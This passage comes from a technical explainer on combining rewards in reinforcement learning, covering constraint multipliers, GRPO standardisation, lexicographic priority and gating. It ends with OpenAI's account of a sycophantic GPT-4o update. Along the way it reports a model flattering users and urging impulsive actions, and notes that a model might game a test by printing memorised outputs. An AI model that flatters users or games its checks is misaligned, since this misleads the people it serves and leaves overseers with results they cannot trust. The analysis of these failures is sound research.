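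The right multiplier varied widely with the task and the limit. At a limit of 25, it was 0.73 for pushing a box and 4.33 for pressing buttons, even though Spoor and colleagues had equalised the sizes of the two gradients. Tightening the limit to 10 for the button task raised the multiplier to 7.95. The table gives the average return and cost over the last 5% of training for five of the 16 combinations of task and limit.

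| Task and limit | Fixed multiplier | Ordinary update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | Return 5.8, cost 8.5 | Return 6.6, cost 9.1 | Return 22.3, cost 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | Return 23.8, cost 25.5 | Return 22.8, cost 25.5 | Return 24.7, cost 30.8 |
| Button, 25 | Return 3.8, cost 14.1 | Return 5.6, cost 26.7 | Return 5.4, cost 24.9 |
| Hopper, 25 | Return 1,292, cost 6.3 | Return 1,683, cost 24.5 | Return 1,444, cost 26.6 |
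| Ant, 400 | Return 4,023, cost 506 | Return 2,727, cost 323 | Return 2,204, cost 377 |

Among the methods whose average cost stayed within the limit, the ordinary update had the highest return in seven of the 16 cases, PID in six and the fixed multiplier in two. In the remaining case, Goal with a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit. Of the 48 averages, 18 were over the limit: seven each for PID and the fixed multiplier, and four for the ordinary update. Some exceeded it by less than one unit and others by far more. On Goal with a limit of 10, for example, PID had an average cost of 27.5 and more than three times the return of the methods that stayed within the limit.

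The fixed multiplier was chosen with hindsight and still often missed the limit, partly because runs with the same multiplier varied widely. On the Ant task, with a limit of 400, the standard deviation of its cost across runs was 296, so the average can be within the limit while individual robots are well over it.

The comparison is less informative about PID control in general, because Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with no derivative part and with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. They describe this setting as the most common choice in practice, but it may have changed the multiplier too slowly. If the multiplier changes once per 20,000 steps, as the training schedule suggests, an excess of 17 raises the integral part by only about 3 over the whole run, while the best fixed multiplier for Goal at a limit of 10 was 4.67. Stooke and colleagues mostly used larger values of K_P and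 K_I.

### Multipliers in GRPO

Group comparisons cause a further problem, because GRPO can disconnect the multiplier from its effect. Girgis and colleagues analysed the obvious way to add limits to GRPO, which is to subtract the costs from the reward, each multiplied by its λ, and then standardise the total S within the group. The update from one group is then D/σ_S, where

D = λ₀·N_main − λ₁·N₁ − λ₂·N₂ − …

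Here N_main is the direction in parameter space that raises the main reward, N_k is the direction that raises cost k, λ₀ is the weight on the main reward, and σ_S is the standard deviation of S. Their theorem gives the effect of a change in one multiplier. Treating the multipliers as independent, it is

∂(D/σ_S)/∂λ_k = −N_k/σ_S + D·Cov(S, C_k)/σ_S³

The first part is the stronger push away from cost k that the designer wants. The second part comes from the denominator. A response with a high cost k usually has a low total, so its covariance with the total is negative. Raising λ_k therefore shrinks the whole update, including the parts for the main reward and the other costs.

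For example, suppose the main reward and two costs are uncorrelated, have equal standard deviations and all have a weight of 1. Each then has an effective weight of 0.58. Raising the first cost's multiplier to 3 increases that cost's effective weight to 0.90 but lowers the other two to 0.30. This roughly halves the penalty on the second cost, even though its multiplier has not changed.

Within a group, this changes the size of the update but not the balance between the second cost and the main reward. The balance shifts across groups because each group has its own denominator. In the extreme case, only one term varies within a group, and its weight cancels. A multiplier near zero then penalises a violation as strongly as a large multiplier would. Similarly, a near-zero weight on the main reward does not weaken it in groups where every response meets the limits.

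As a remedy, Girgis and colleagues standardise each term separately before adding them, as MO-GRPO and GDPO do. They acknowledge that this does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) leaves the standard deviation out of its derivation for the same reason. It gives a language agent a separate multiplier for each possible budget. Each multiplier rises when the share of attempts that exceed the budget is above a set limit, and falls when the share is below it.

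The cancellation appeared in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal while stepping on lava and running low on battery each at most 1% of the time. When the algorithm added the terms before standardising them, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When it standardised each term separately, the rates rose to about the permitted 1%, and learning was more stable across five runs. In a related test with fixed weights, a lava weight of only 0.01 nearly eliminated lava visits when the algorithm added the terms first.

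The driving experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from images. The main objective combined progress with comfort and similar qualities. The model also had to avoid collisions that were its fault, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction, each in 99% of scenes. The table gives results on difficult test scenes. The overall score for a scene is zero if the car breaks any of these rules or runs a red light.

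| Method | On drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Fixed weights, terms added first | 64.3% | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Fixed weights, each standardised | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Limits, terms added first | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Limits, each standardised | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
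| Limits with PPO | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

With fixed weights of 0.8 for the drivable area and 0.05 for the main objective, the car left the road more often after training than before. Cancellation could explain this, because progress can differ between responses even when they all stay on the road. Limits worked much better than fixed weights, and standardising each term separately improved the results further. When the terms were added before standardisation, compliance stayed below 99% throughout training, even as the drivable-area multiplier approached its maximum, and progress kept rising for some time. The drivable-area and progress figures are for real scenes.

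No method reached 99% for the drivable area on the test scenes. PPO with limits used no group standardisation and performed about as well overall as the best version of GRPO, but it needed a second network to estimate returns.

For grade-school mathematics, Girgis and colleagues reversed the usual roles by making brevity the main objective and correctness a requirement, along with a valid format and a whole-number answer. In the earlier run by Li and colleagues, the rule lowered the brevity weight once enough answers were short, but it did not respond when correctness collapsed. Making correctness a requirement avoids this weakness. The table shows the share of correct answers and the average length in tokens on test problems.

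| Model and required correctness | GDPO | Limits, terms added first | Limits, each standardised | Limits with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 75% | 62.9%, 297 | 64.0%, 247 | 71.2%, 293 | 60.4%, 347 |
| 3B, 90% | 77.0%, 330 | 75.1%, 335 | 80.2%, 350 | 64.2%, 753 |
| 7B, 95% | 76.8%, 127 | 73.1%, 120 | 88.7%, 257 | 89.1%, 328 |

At 7B, separate standardisation gained 12 points of correctness over GDPO but used twice as many tokens. This fits the requirement that enough answers be correct before they are shortened. The experiment has no run trained on correctness alone, so it does not show how much the push for brevity still reduced accuracy. All the models with limits met the correctness requirement on the training problems, but none met it on the test problems.

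### Where the limit comes from

Unlike a weight of 0.8, a limit of 25 seconds means the same thing for any robot and any reward scale. The designer can also use the multiplier λ that training settles on to estimate how changing the limit would affect the main return. In the basic method, λ equals the slope of the best main return against the limit. If λ settles at 0.4, relaxing the limit from 25 to 26 seconds would gain about 0.4 points of main return. Spoor and colleagues found that this slope can vary greatly within one task. When a robot had to circle while staying inside boundaries, tightening the limit to about 20 reduced the return only slightly, but tightening it further reduced the return a great deal. They therefore recommend testing several limits.

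Sometimes the right limit is unknown. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al.), an early application of learned multipliers to language models, starts from this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from reward models, neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Because their predictions are imperfect, training too hard on them usually keeps raising the predicted score while people's actual preference levels off or falls, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes.

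Moskovitz et al. studied this in rewards made of several such models. They found that the point where a higher score stops being useful depends heavily on how the component models correlate. They used these points as limits, with multipliers as the weights, to keep each score in the range where it still predicts human ratings. The limits cap rewards rather than costs because the harm comes from too much reward.

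Finding the points takes extra work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method for comparison. To find the points, it first trained models without a KL penalty and plotted their scores against those of a more trusted "gold" reward model. Moskovitz et al. also developed a search that finds the points during a single run. Either way, the designer needs a measure of quality more reliable than the rewards being limited.

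A limit also has to be attainable. Girgis and colleagues set different correctness requirements for their three model sizes because a demanding one can be impossible for a small model. They warn that one impossible limit can stall progress on all the others, because its multiplier keeps growing and reduces their influence. If a multiplier rises steadily while the quantity it constrains stays flat, the limit may be unattainable, although the learner may just be slow. Girgis and colleagues suggest tightening limits gradually during training, which is close to what ADRC does with its temporary limit.

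The gap between training and test results, by contrast, is a reason to set a stricter limit. A designer who needs 95% correctness in use may have to require more than that in training. Spoor and colleagues raise the possibility that cost limits also need to be stricter in training, because individual runs vary so much. The right margin depends on the task, and one that is too large can make an attainable limit impossible to meet.

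## Does putting the objectives in order of priority work?

Setting a limit requires a number, and the designer may not know how much safety or accuracy is attainable. With an order of priority, the designer instead states that safety comes before speed, and training improves speed only where this does not reduce safety. Applied strictly, however, such an order can leave the lower objective with no influence, so practical versions often reintroduce a number as a cap or a tolerance. A simpler method, gating, applies the priority to each attempt and gives the side reward only if that attempt meets the main objective. Gating has worked well with language models, but it still lets the model trade some correctness for the side reward, and it does not suit every side goal.

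### Ranking policies like words in a dictionary

Lexicographic order ranks policies the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. With two objectives, one policy beats another if its average main return is higher, or if their average main returns are equal and its average side return is higher. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, were among the first to build learning algorithms on this order.

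Gábor and colleagues' main example is a hungry ass halfway between two plates of food. While it eats from one plate, someone may steal the other. If getting food is the first priority and preventing theft the second, the thefts will hardly ever matter, because two plans seldom provide exactly the same amount of food. Gábor and colleagues therefore cap the food score at the amount the ass needs to survive. Every plan that keeps it alive then has the same food score, and the number of stolen plates decides between them. As they point out, a lower-priority objective is useful only when the main objective has several optimal solutions.

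The thorough, balanced and terse policies from earlier have main and side scores of (10, 0), (4, 5) and (0, 10). Strict priority order picks the thorough policy, and would do so even if the balanced one scored (9.99, 1,000). If the main score is capped at 4, the thorough and balanced policies tie on it, and the balanced one wins on its side score. No weighting of the two scores could have picked the balanced policy, because its scores lie below the line joining those of the other two.

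Gábor and colleagues tested prioritized objectives on tic-tac-toe. The main objective was to win or draw, and the second was to finish quickly. Against four of five opponents, the learner with both objectives won in about 3.3 steps on average, compared with 4.2 for a learner with only the main one. It could also reach fewer losing endings. Much of this advantage came from exploration, because the step counts for untried moves started at zero, which made those moves look attractive. When the single-objective learner used a standard exploration method, its results were comparable.

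Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, examine what a designer must believe for a strict priority order to be right. Ordinary utility theory assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. A designer rejects this assumption by treating one outcome as infinitely bad, so that any plan with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe plan. No single utility number can express such preferences, but a list of numbers compared in order can.

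In the four-step planning example, some moves carry a 10% chance of disaster. From one state, the best plan is to give up a large reward to lower that risk. From another, both directions are equally risky, so the best plan is to pursue the reward. The same priority order would require giving up any amount of reward to lower the chance of disaster from two in a billion to one in a billion, which few designers would want.

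### When a small weight does the same job

A weighted sum can sometimes reproduce the order. Suppose every policy that falls short of the best main return does so by at least Δ, and side returns span a range of at most B. Switching from the best policy to one that is worse on the main objective then loses at least Δ and gains at most w·B. The switch never pays if

0 < w < Δ/B

Among policies that tie for the best main return, any positive weight selects the one with the highest side return, so the weighted sum has the same best policy as the lexicographic order. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, checking the deterministic policies is enough, because a randomised policy's score is an average of theirs.

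If the balanced policy scores (6, 5) instead of (4, 5), Δ is 4 and B is 10, so any weight below 0.4 is safe. The thorough policy stays best up to a weight of 0.8. The bound is cautious because it assumes the smallest loss on the main objective could come with the largest gain on the side term.

Δ is the difference between the best and second-best main returns, so finding it more or less requires solving the task. It can also be tiny. If a program reaches a certain state once in a million attempts, and a mistake there loses 1 point, then Δ is at most a millionth. With side returns between 0 and 1, the weight would have to be below a millionth. Measuring the average of a pass-or-fail score that precisely could take about 250 billion attempts.

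With continuous actions, there may be no gap between the best main score and the next best. Suppose a robot chooses a speed a, its main score is 1 − (1 − a)², and a side term subtracts w·a for energy. The main score is highest at a speed of 1, but the sum is highest at 1 − w/2, so every positive weight slows the robot down. At w = 0.1, the speed is 0.95 and the main score drops by only 0.0025. A designer would rarely object to such a small drop, which suggests that a strict order is often unnecessary.

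A weight below Δ/B puts the best policy first but can still rank the others in the wrong order. A policy that scores (5, 0) ranks above one that scores (4.99, 10) in lexicographic order, but any weight above 0.001 reverses them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single reward based on the current state and action cannot reproduce the lexicographic ranking of all policies, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree. Making one chosen deterministic policy optimal is easier, but they consider the full ranking more important because training on hard problems seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

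### Learning the objectives in order

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed two kinds of algorithm that follow the order directly, with a little slack at each step. A policy passes the main objective if its return is within ε₁ of the best possible. The policies that pass must then come within ε₂ of the best return any of them achieves on the next objective, and so on down the list.

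The value-based algorithm learns a separate Q-value for each objective, an estimate of the return that follows each action. In every state, it chooses an action in three steps:

1. Keep the actions whose main Q-value is within a tolerance τ of the highest.
2. Among these, keep the actions whose Q-value on the next objective is within τ of the highest, and repeat for any further objectives.
3. Pick at random from whatever is left.

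Suppose three actions have main and side Q-values of (10, 1), (9.9, 5) and (7, 9). A tolerance of 0.05 selects the first, 0.2 the second and 3 the third. The algorithm also restricts future actions to the permitted set when it updates its estimates for a lower objective. The method of Gábor and colleagues corresponds to a tolerance of zero, which is fragile because two noisy estimates are almost never exactly equal.

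Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm finds a lexicographically optimal policy in finite problems if it keeps trying every action in every state and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between two actions' true Q-values. They admit that nobody can generally know this difference in advance, so the result still depends on the unknown gap Δ in another form. Read literally, the condition also rules out exact ties, the only case in which a lower objective affects the choice of action. They presumably meant the smallest nonzero difference.

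For a tolerance τ of any size, they prove a weaker guarantee, that the main return is at most τ/(1 − γ) below the best. The agent can use the tolerance at every step, so with γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.2 per step allows a total loss of up to 20.

The policy-based algorithm uses Lagrange multipliers. It improves the main objective first, then improves the next one on the condition that the main return stays within a small tolerance of the level it has reached. The designer does not have to guess this limit, because it comes from what the agent has achieved. Running these stages in sequence could be slow, so the algorithm runs them together and gives lower objectives smaller learning rates. Each update is then a weighted sum whose weights change during training. If the underlying learning method reliably finds a good policy for one reward, this version finds a good policy in the lexicographic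 sense, with a slack that depends on what the neural network can represent.

In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues gave cost priority over reward. They ran each algorithm ten times in three environments and compared theirs with three methods that use limits.

- **Balancing a pole without leaving a safe zone:** All the lexicographic versions learned fairly safe policies. The value-based one earned about as much reward as algorithms that ignored safety, and the policy-based ones earned less because they reduced the cost more aggressively.
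- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares:** The value-based version was the safest of all the methods but earned no reward. The policy-based versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the methods with limits.
- **Driving through a busy intersection:** Every method had about as many collisions as a car that acts at random, but the cars still learned to reach their destination more often.

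The result on the grid may follow directly from the priority order. The environment pushes the agent in a random direction 10% of the time, so passing unsafe squares carries some risk. An agent that puts safety strictly first should stay away from them, even if it never reaches the goal.

Skalse and colleagues describe the intersection result as failing gracefully, because the algorithm moves on to the second objective when the first is too difficult. A designer who put safety first would probably disagree if the car arrives more often but still crashes as much as a car acting at random. With a fixed limit, the designer could at least notice the problem from a multiplier that keeps climbing. Here the limit is whatever level the car has already reached, so a poor level can count as success.

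### How a threshold can make an agent miss its goal

A designer who wants the lower objectives to matter can cap the higher ones, as Gábor and colleagues did with food. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish absolute thresholds, such as arriving within 30 minutes, from relative slacks, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest route. Both cause trouble for algorithms that learn Q-values.

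Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action to the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. This works because the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. A threshold on a whole trip breaks that assumption. If a robot may cross only one penalised tile per trip, it needs to know whether it has already crossed one before it crosses another, but the Q-value of a move depends only on where the robot is now. Tercan and Prabhu credit earlier researchers with finding this type of failure.

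They add a maze in which the agent's main objective is to reach a goal, the only place it earns a reward, and its second objective is to avoid penalised tiles. The algorithm of Gábor and colleagues caps every Q-value at the threshold. With discounting, only the last move into the goal can reach the cap. Everywhere else, the main objective alone determines the move, so the agent takes the shortest route and ignores the penalties. Without discounting, every move reaches the cap because the agent could always arrive later, so the main objective no longer gives it a reason to go to the goal.

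Tercan and Prabhu don't work through the case of a slack, but a small calculation shows the problem. Suppose the goal is worth 1 point and γ is 0.9. The direct route takes two moves and crosses a penalised tile, while a detour that avoids penalised tiles takes four. The agent can also walk into a wall, which leaves it where it is.

| First move | Main Q-value | Slack needed to permit it |
|---|---|---|
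| Direct route | 0.90 | 0 |
| Into the wall | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Clean detour | 0.73 | 0.17 |

Any slack large enough to allow the detour also allows walking into the wall, because each Q-value is calculated as if the agent will set off on the next step. Neither move incurs a penalty, so the second objective doesn't favour either, and the agent can stay at the start forever. With a slack below 0.09, the agent reaches the goal but always crosses the penalised tile. Discounting makes every longer route worse on the main objective, so the second objective never affects the agent's choice.

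These failures depend on the task. If the second objective is to save time, that objective alone pushes the agent towards the goal, and Tercan and Prabhu cite an experiment of this kind in which the thresholded method worked.

Their own method uses policy gradients instead of Q-values. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold. When the gradient for that objective conflicts with the gradient for a higher-priority one, the method replaces it with the nearest direction that still improves the higher-priority objective.

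Earlier work allowed any direction along which the higher-priority objective does not fall at first. But steps have finite length, and on a curved surface a step that starts out level can end lower. Tercan and Prabhu therefore add a safety margin of a few degrees. Suppose the main gradient is (1, 0) and the side gradient is (−1, 1). Without a margin, the side gradient is bent to (0, 1). With a margin of 10 degrees, it is bent to about (0.14, 0.80), and following it slightly improves the main objective as well.

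With small enough steps, the method provably raises the current objective without lowering higher-priority ones, until no direction does both. The proof assumes that each objective is a smooth concave function of the parameters, which is not true of neural networks in general. In the maze where reaching the goal came first, four of ten runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time. In a second maze, where avoiding penalties came first and speed second, seven of ten runs did.

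In a third task, an agent had to find a particular fruit in a binary tree according to six ranked nutrients. The new method succeeded with the right margin, while the thresholded Q-learner and the version without a margin both failed. These problems are very small, and a success rate of four in ten on a maze is not encouraging. However, Tercan and Prabhu used one of the simplest and noisiest policy-gradient methods, and they expect better ones to help.

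They also describe a way to reuse the constrained methods from the previous section. The designer first solves the problem with only the most important threshold, then adds the others one at a time, in order of priority, until the thresholds can't all be met. This takes up to one full training run per objective.

### Priority within each attempt

GRPO with a very small side weight already applies a kind of priority. When the responses in a group differ in correctness, correctness dominates the update, and when they tie, the side term determines it. But responses can also tie because they are all wrong, and a side term that rewards brevity then trains the model to give short wrong answers. Gating removes the side reward from wrong answers, so brevity breaks ties only between correct ones.

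Li and colleagues call their version Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG). With one side term, the reward is

R = R_main·(1 + λ·R_side) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets the value of the side reward and is a fixed number here, not a Lagrange multiplier. With λ = 1, the possible outcomes score as follows.

| Response | Equal sum, halved | Paid only if both are earned | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |
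| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A strict lexicographic order would still put a short wrong answer above a long wrong one. The gate deliberately leaves them tied.

Li and colleagues prove that gating reverses the result of their takeover theorem in the same three-action model. With gating, a response that earns only the side reward gets the lowest possible score, so its advantage within a group is never positive. The main-favouring action has a positive average advantage as long as honest attempts sometimes succeed, so its probability approaches 1 from any starting point and for any positive λ.

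The theorem leaves out an important trade-off between accuracy and brevity. In the three-action model, the side-favouring and main-favouring actions are equally likely to earn both rewards, so a model can never gain by giving shorter answers that are right less often, though a real model can. With λ = 1, the gated reward favours a model that is right 60% of the time and always short, which averages 0.60, over one that is right 90% of the time and always long, which averages 0.45.

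However, the gate limits this loss to a fixed fraction of the attainable accuracy, which a plain sum does not. Let p be the best accuracy that any policy can reach. A policy with that accuracy earns at least p/(1 + λ) under the gate, and no policy can earn more than its own accuracy, so the best policy for the gated reward is right at least p/(1 + λ) of the time. With λ = 0.1, it keeps at least 91% of the attainable accuracy, however hard the task is. A plain sum with a weight of 0.1 guarantees only p − 0.1. If the best attainable accuracy is 5%, a model that is never right may score highest under the sum, while the gated optimum is right at least 4.5% of the time.

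### Results with language models

Li and colleagues set λ to 1 and trained the gated models on the mathematics and programming tasks described earlier. For the reward that pays for answers under 200 tokens, the results were:

| Model and reward | pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 4.3% |
| 1.7B, paid only if both are earned | 0.142 | 9 | 12.5% |
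| 1.7B, gated | 0.453 | 220 | 16.4% |
| 4B, correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| 4B, paid only if both are earned | 0.219 | 9 | 20.5% |
| 4B, gated | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

Compared with training on correctness alone, gating made the 4B model's answers 44% shorter and lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points. For the 1.7B model, the figures were 33% and three points. The drop in pass@4 matters, but a designer could reasonably accept it in exchange for shorter answers.

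The reward for negative answers tests whether a gate can limit the effect of a faulty side term. Few correct answers are negative, so the gated models could rarely earn this reward. Their accuracy and their share of negative answers, about 3% to 4%, stayed the same as with correctness alone. In programming, gating also kept pass@4 close to the correctness-only level while reducing the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds for the 4B model and from 359 to 307 for the 1.7B model. Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also stayed near their references.

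The rule that rewards only joint success differs from gating only in giving nothing for a correct long answer, so it does not reinforce long reasoning. The rule failed when the side reward was for negative answers. A response could then score only on the 5% or so of problems whose correct answer is negative, and the 4B model ended up giving a negative answer 76% of the time. A gate should therefore restrict the side reward but not the main reward.

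Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, which is a gate of the same kind. With equal weights, the combined reward matches TAG with λ = 1 apart from a factor of two, which cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. GDPO still standardises the two rewards separately. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy with equal weights and, in brackets, the share of its answers over the 4,000-token limit.

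| Benchmark | GRPO, ordinary | GRPO, gated | GDPO, ordinary | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| AMC | 83.8% (0.6%) | 82.9% (8.6%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| MATH | 94.1% (0.5%) | 93.2% (2.7%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
| Minerva | 53.2% (0.2%) | 53.2% (2.5%) | 53.8% (0.1%) | 53.4% (1.0%) |
| Olympiad | 60.2% (1.1%) | 59.1% (10.3%) | 59.7% (0.4%) | 60.8% (6.2%) |

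On AIME, where the length limit was hardest to meet, gating with GDPO raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% the model scored before training. It also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. On the other benchmarks, accuracy rose by at most about two points. With GRPO, gating improved accuracy only on AIME and slightly lowered it on three of the other four.

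Liu and colleagues conclude that GDPO makes better use of the relaxed limit. The figures fit that conclusion but do not establish why it would be so. Their training curves support the basic purpose of the gate, because the early drop in correctness shrank to a slight dip and the model then recovered.

### A gate that opens gradually

The main score is not always 0 or 1. After the plain sum of five terms led to the decline of his search agent, Verma multiplied the side terms by a gate that depends on F1, the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one:

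reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·S

Here S is the weighted total of the side terms, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate F1·σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

Verma gives two reasons to prefer a smooth gate to one that is either open or shut. The first is that a smooth reward is differentiable and therefore gives more stable updates, but this does not apply to GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. The second, stronger reason is that an answer that is nearly right still gets partial credit for using its sources well, so the agent has something to learn from before its answers are perfect. If the main score is always 0 or 1, the smooth gate differs from the open-or-shut gate only by the constant 0.73.

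Three of the four side terms are penalties, and the gate removes these from wrong answers too. An agent that answers wrongly can therefore repeat searches or send malformed commands without being penalized. The designer also has to keep the penalties small enough that S doesn't fall below about −1.37, because a perfect answer would then have a negative total and score worse than a completely wrong one.

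Verma reports that the agent no longer raised its reward by getting worse at the task. A version without the gate did not collapse but did worse, and one whose gate did not adapt to F1 did worst of the versions that changed the reward's structure. He gives no detailed figures for this comparison, and his runs also used a separate technique to stabilise exploration, so the results support the idea but don't show how much the gate contributed.

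### Where gating falls short

A gate can still make some correct answers less likely. Suppose six of eight responses are correct and short, one is correct and long, and one is wrong. With λ = 1, the long correct answer scores below the group's average and gets an advantage of −0.90, so training makes it less likely. When all eight are correct, the update depends only on length, and λ cancels, as any weight would. This is harmless if the model can give shorter answers without losing accuracy, but repeated pressure to be brief on easy problems may remove reasoning that harder ones need. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues described earlier, one of two runs that rewarded brevity only on correct answers still fell to 59.6% accuracy.

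Hard tasks cause the opposite problem. If a model solves 1% of problems and a fifth of its correct answers are short, it earns the side reward once in 500 attempts. Verma warns that a gate can then block the side terms almost entirely, and recommends training on demonstrations first, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. The gate also gives no reward for keeping wrong answers short. This may explain some of the long answers on AIME, where the gated GDPO model still got 42% of its answers wrong, but Liu and colleagues do not report the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

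Gating is also only as reliable as the main check. In a programming task, for example, a model might pass the tests by printing memorised outputs. Because that program is short and fast, it would earn the full reward of 1, while a genuine but slower solution would earn 0.5. If correctness were the only reward, the two would tie. A gate can therefore strengthen the incentive to cheat a flawed check. Li and colleagues use short probe runs to choose which reward gets priority, but they acknowledge that a reward can pass this test without measuring what the designer wants.

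Some side goals have to hold even when the task fails. For example, an agent that fails to fix a program should still not delete the user's files. Brevity matters less, because a brief wrong answer has little value, so a designer loses little by ignoring brevity on failed attempts. The table compares three ways to reward safe behaviour, each of which gives 1 point for success.

| Attempt | 1-point safety bonus, only on success | Success counts only if safe | 2-point penalty for any violation |
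|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe success | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Safe failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe failure | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Only the penalty scores an unsafe failure lower than a safe one. Reversing the gate, so that success counts only on safe attempts, at least stops the agent from gaining from a violation, but an attempt that is going to fail anyway can still do damage without lowering the score. With the penalty, doing nothing scores 0, which beats trying whenever violations are more than half as common as successes. A limit on the rate of violations across all attempts, successful or not, removes the need to set the size of the penalty in advance, provided the agent can meet the limit and still do the task.

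## What happened in deployed systems, and how was the cause found?

Researchers who study composite rewards usually change one thing at a time and compare the results, but companies often change several things at once when they update a chatbot, and they seldom publish its rewards. OpenAI has described two cases in ChatGPT where an added reward contributed, or probably contributed, to unwanted behaviour. In the first, a 2025 update made the model flatter its users, and the added reward is one of several possible causes. In the second, successive models mentioned goblins more and more often, and OpenAI traced this to a single reward by comparing outputs from training.

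### An update that flattered users

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, to limit the damage, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

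A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains what had changed in training. OpenAI scores responses with several weighted rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI has no evidence that it does so in general.

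OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it published neither the weights nor any run that left out one of the changes. The ratings reward may have had too large a weight, varied more between responses than the other rewards did, or been easier to earn. The primary signal can also lose influence while its own weight stays the same. Under GRPO, a reward that is the only term has an effective weight of 1. Adding an uncorrelated second term with the same weight and spread lowers this to 0.71. (OpenAI does not name the algorithm it used.)

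Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this was a takeover, because that would require comparing it with a run trained on the primary signal alone. Results were generally good on the company's standard tests, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. But the model became less candid. The primary signal had apparently protected candour, and none of the release tests measured it.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

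OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. Each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself, but changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suppose the primary signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.20 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.12. With any one change, the candid answer still scores 0.08 higher, but with all three, the flattering answer scores 0.16 higher.

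| Changes included | Total shift towards flattery | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.12 | Candid |
| Any two | 0.24 | Flattering |
| All three | 0.36 | Flattering |

Testing each change on its own reveals no problem. Removing one change at a time from the finished model does not identify the cause either, because the other two are enough to favour flattery. A designer would have to remove two at once, or measure how much each change shifts the result instead of only checking which answer wins.

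The combined model also passed an A/B test, where the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward trained the model on those same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had become more useful.

The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had not told the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

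OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

These measures are mostly meant to catch a bad model before release. OpenAI said more about training in its first account, where it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. Long-term satisfaction may be a better target, but it is harder to measure and would still need a weight.

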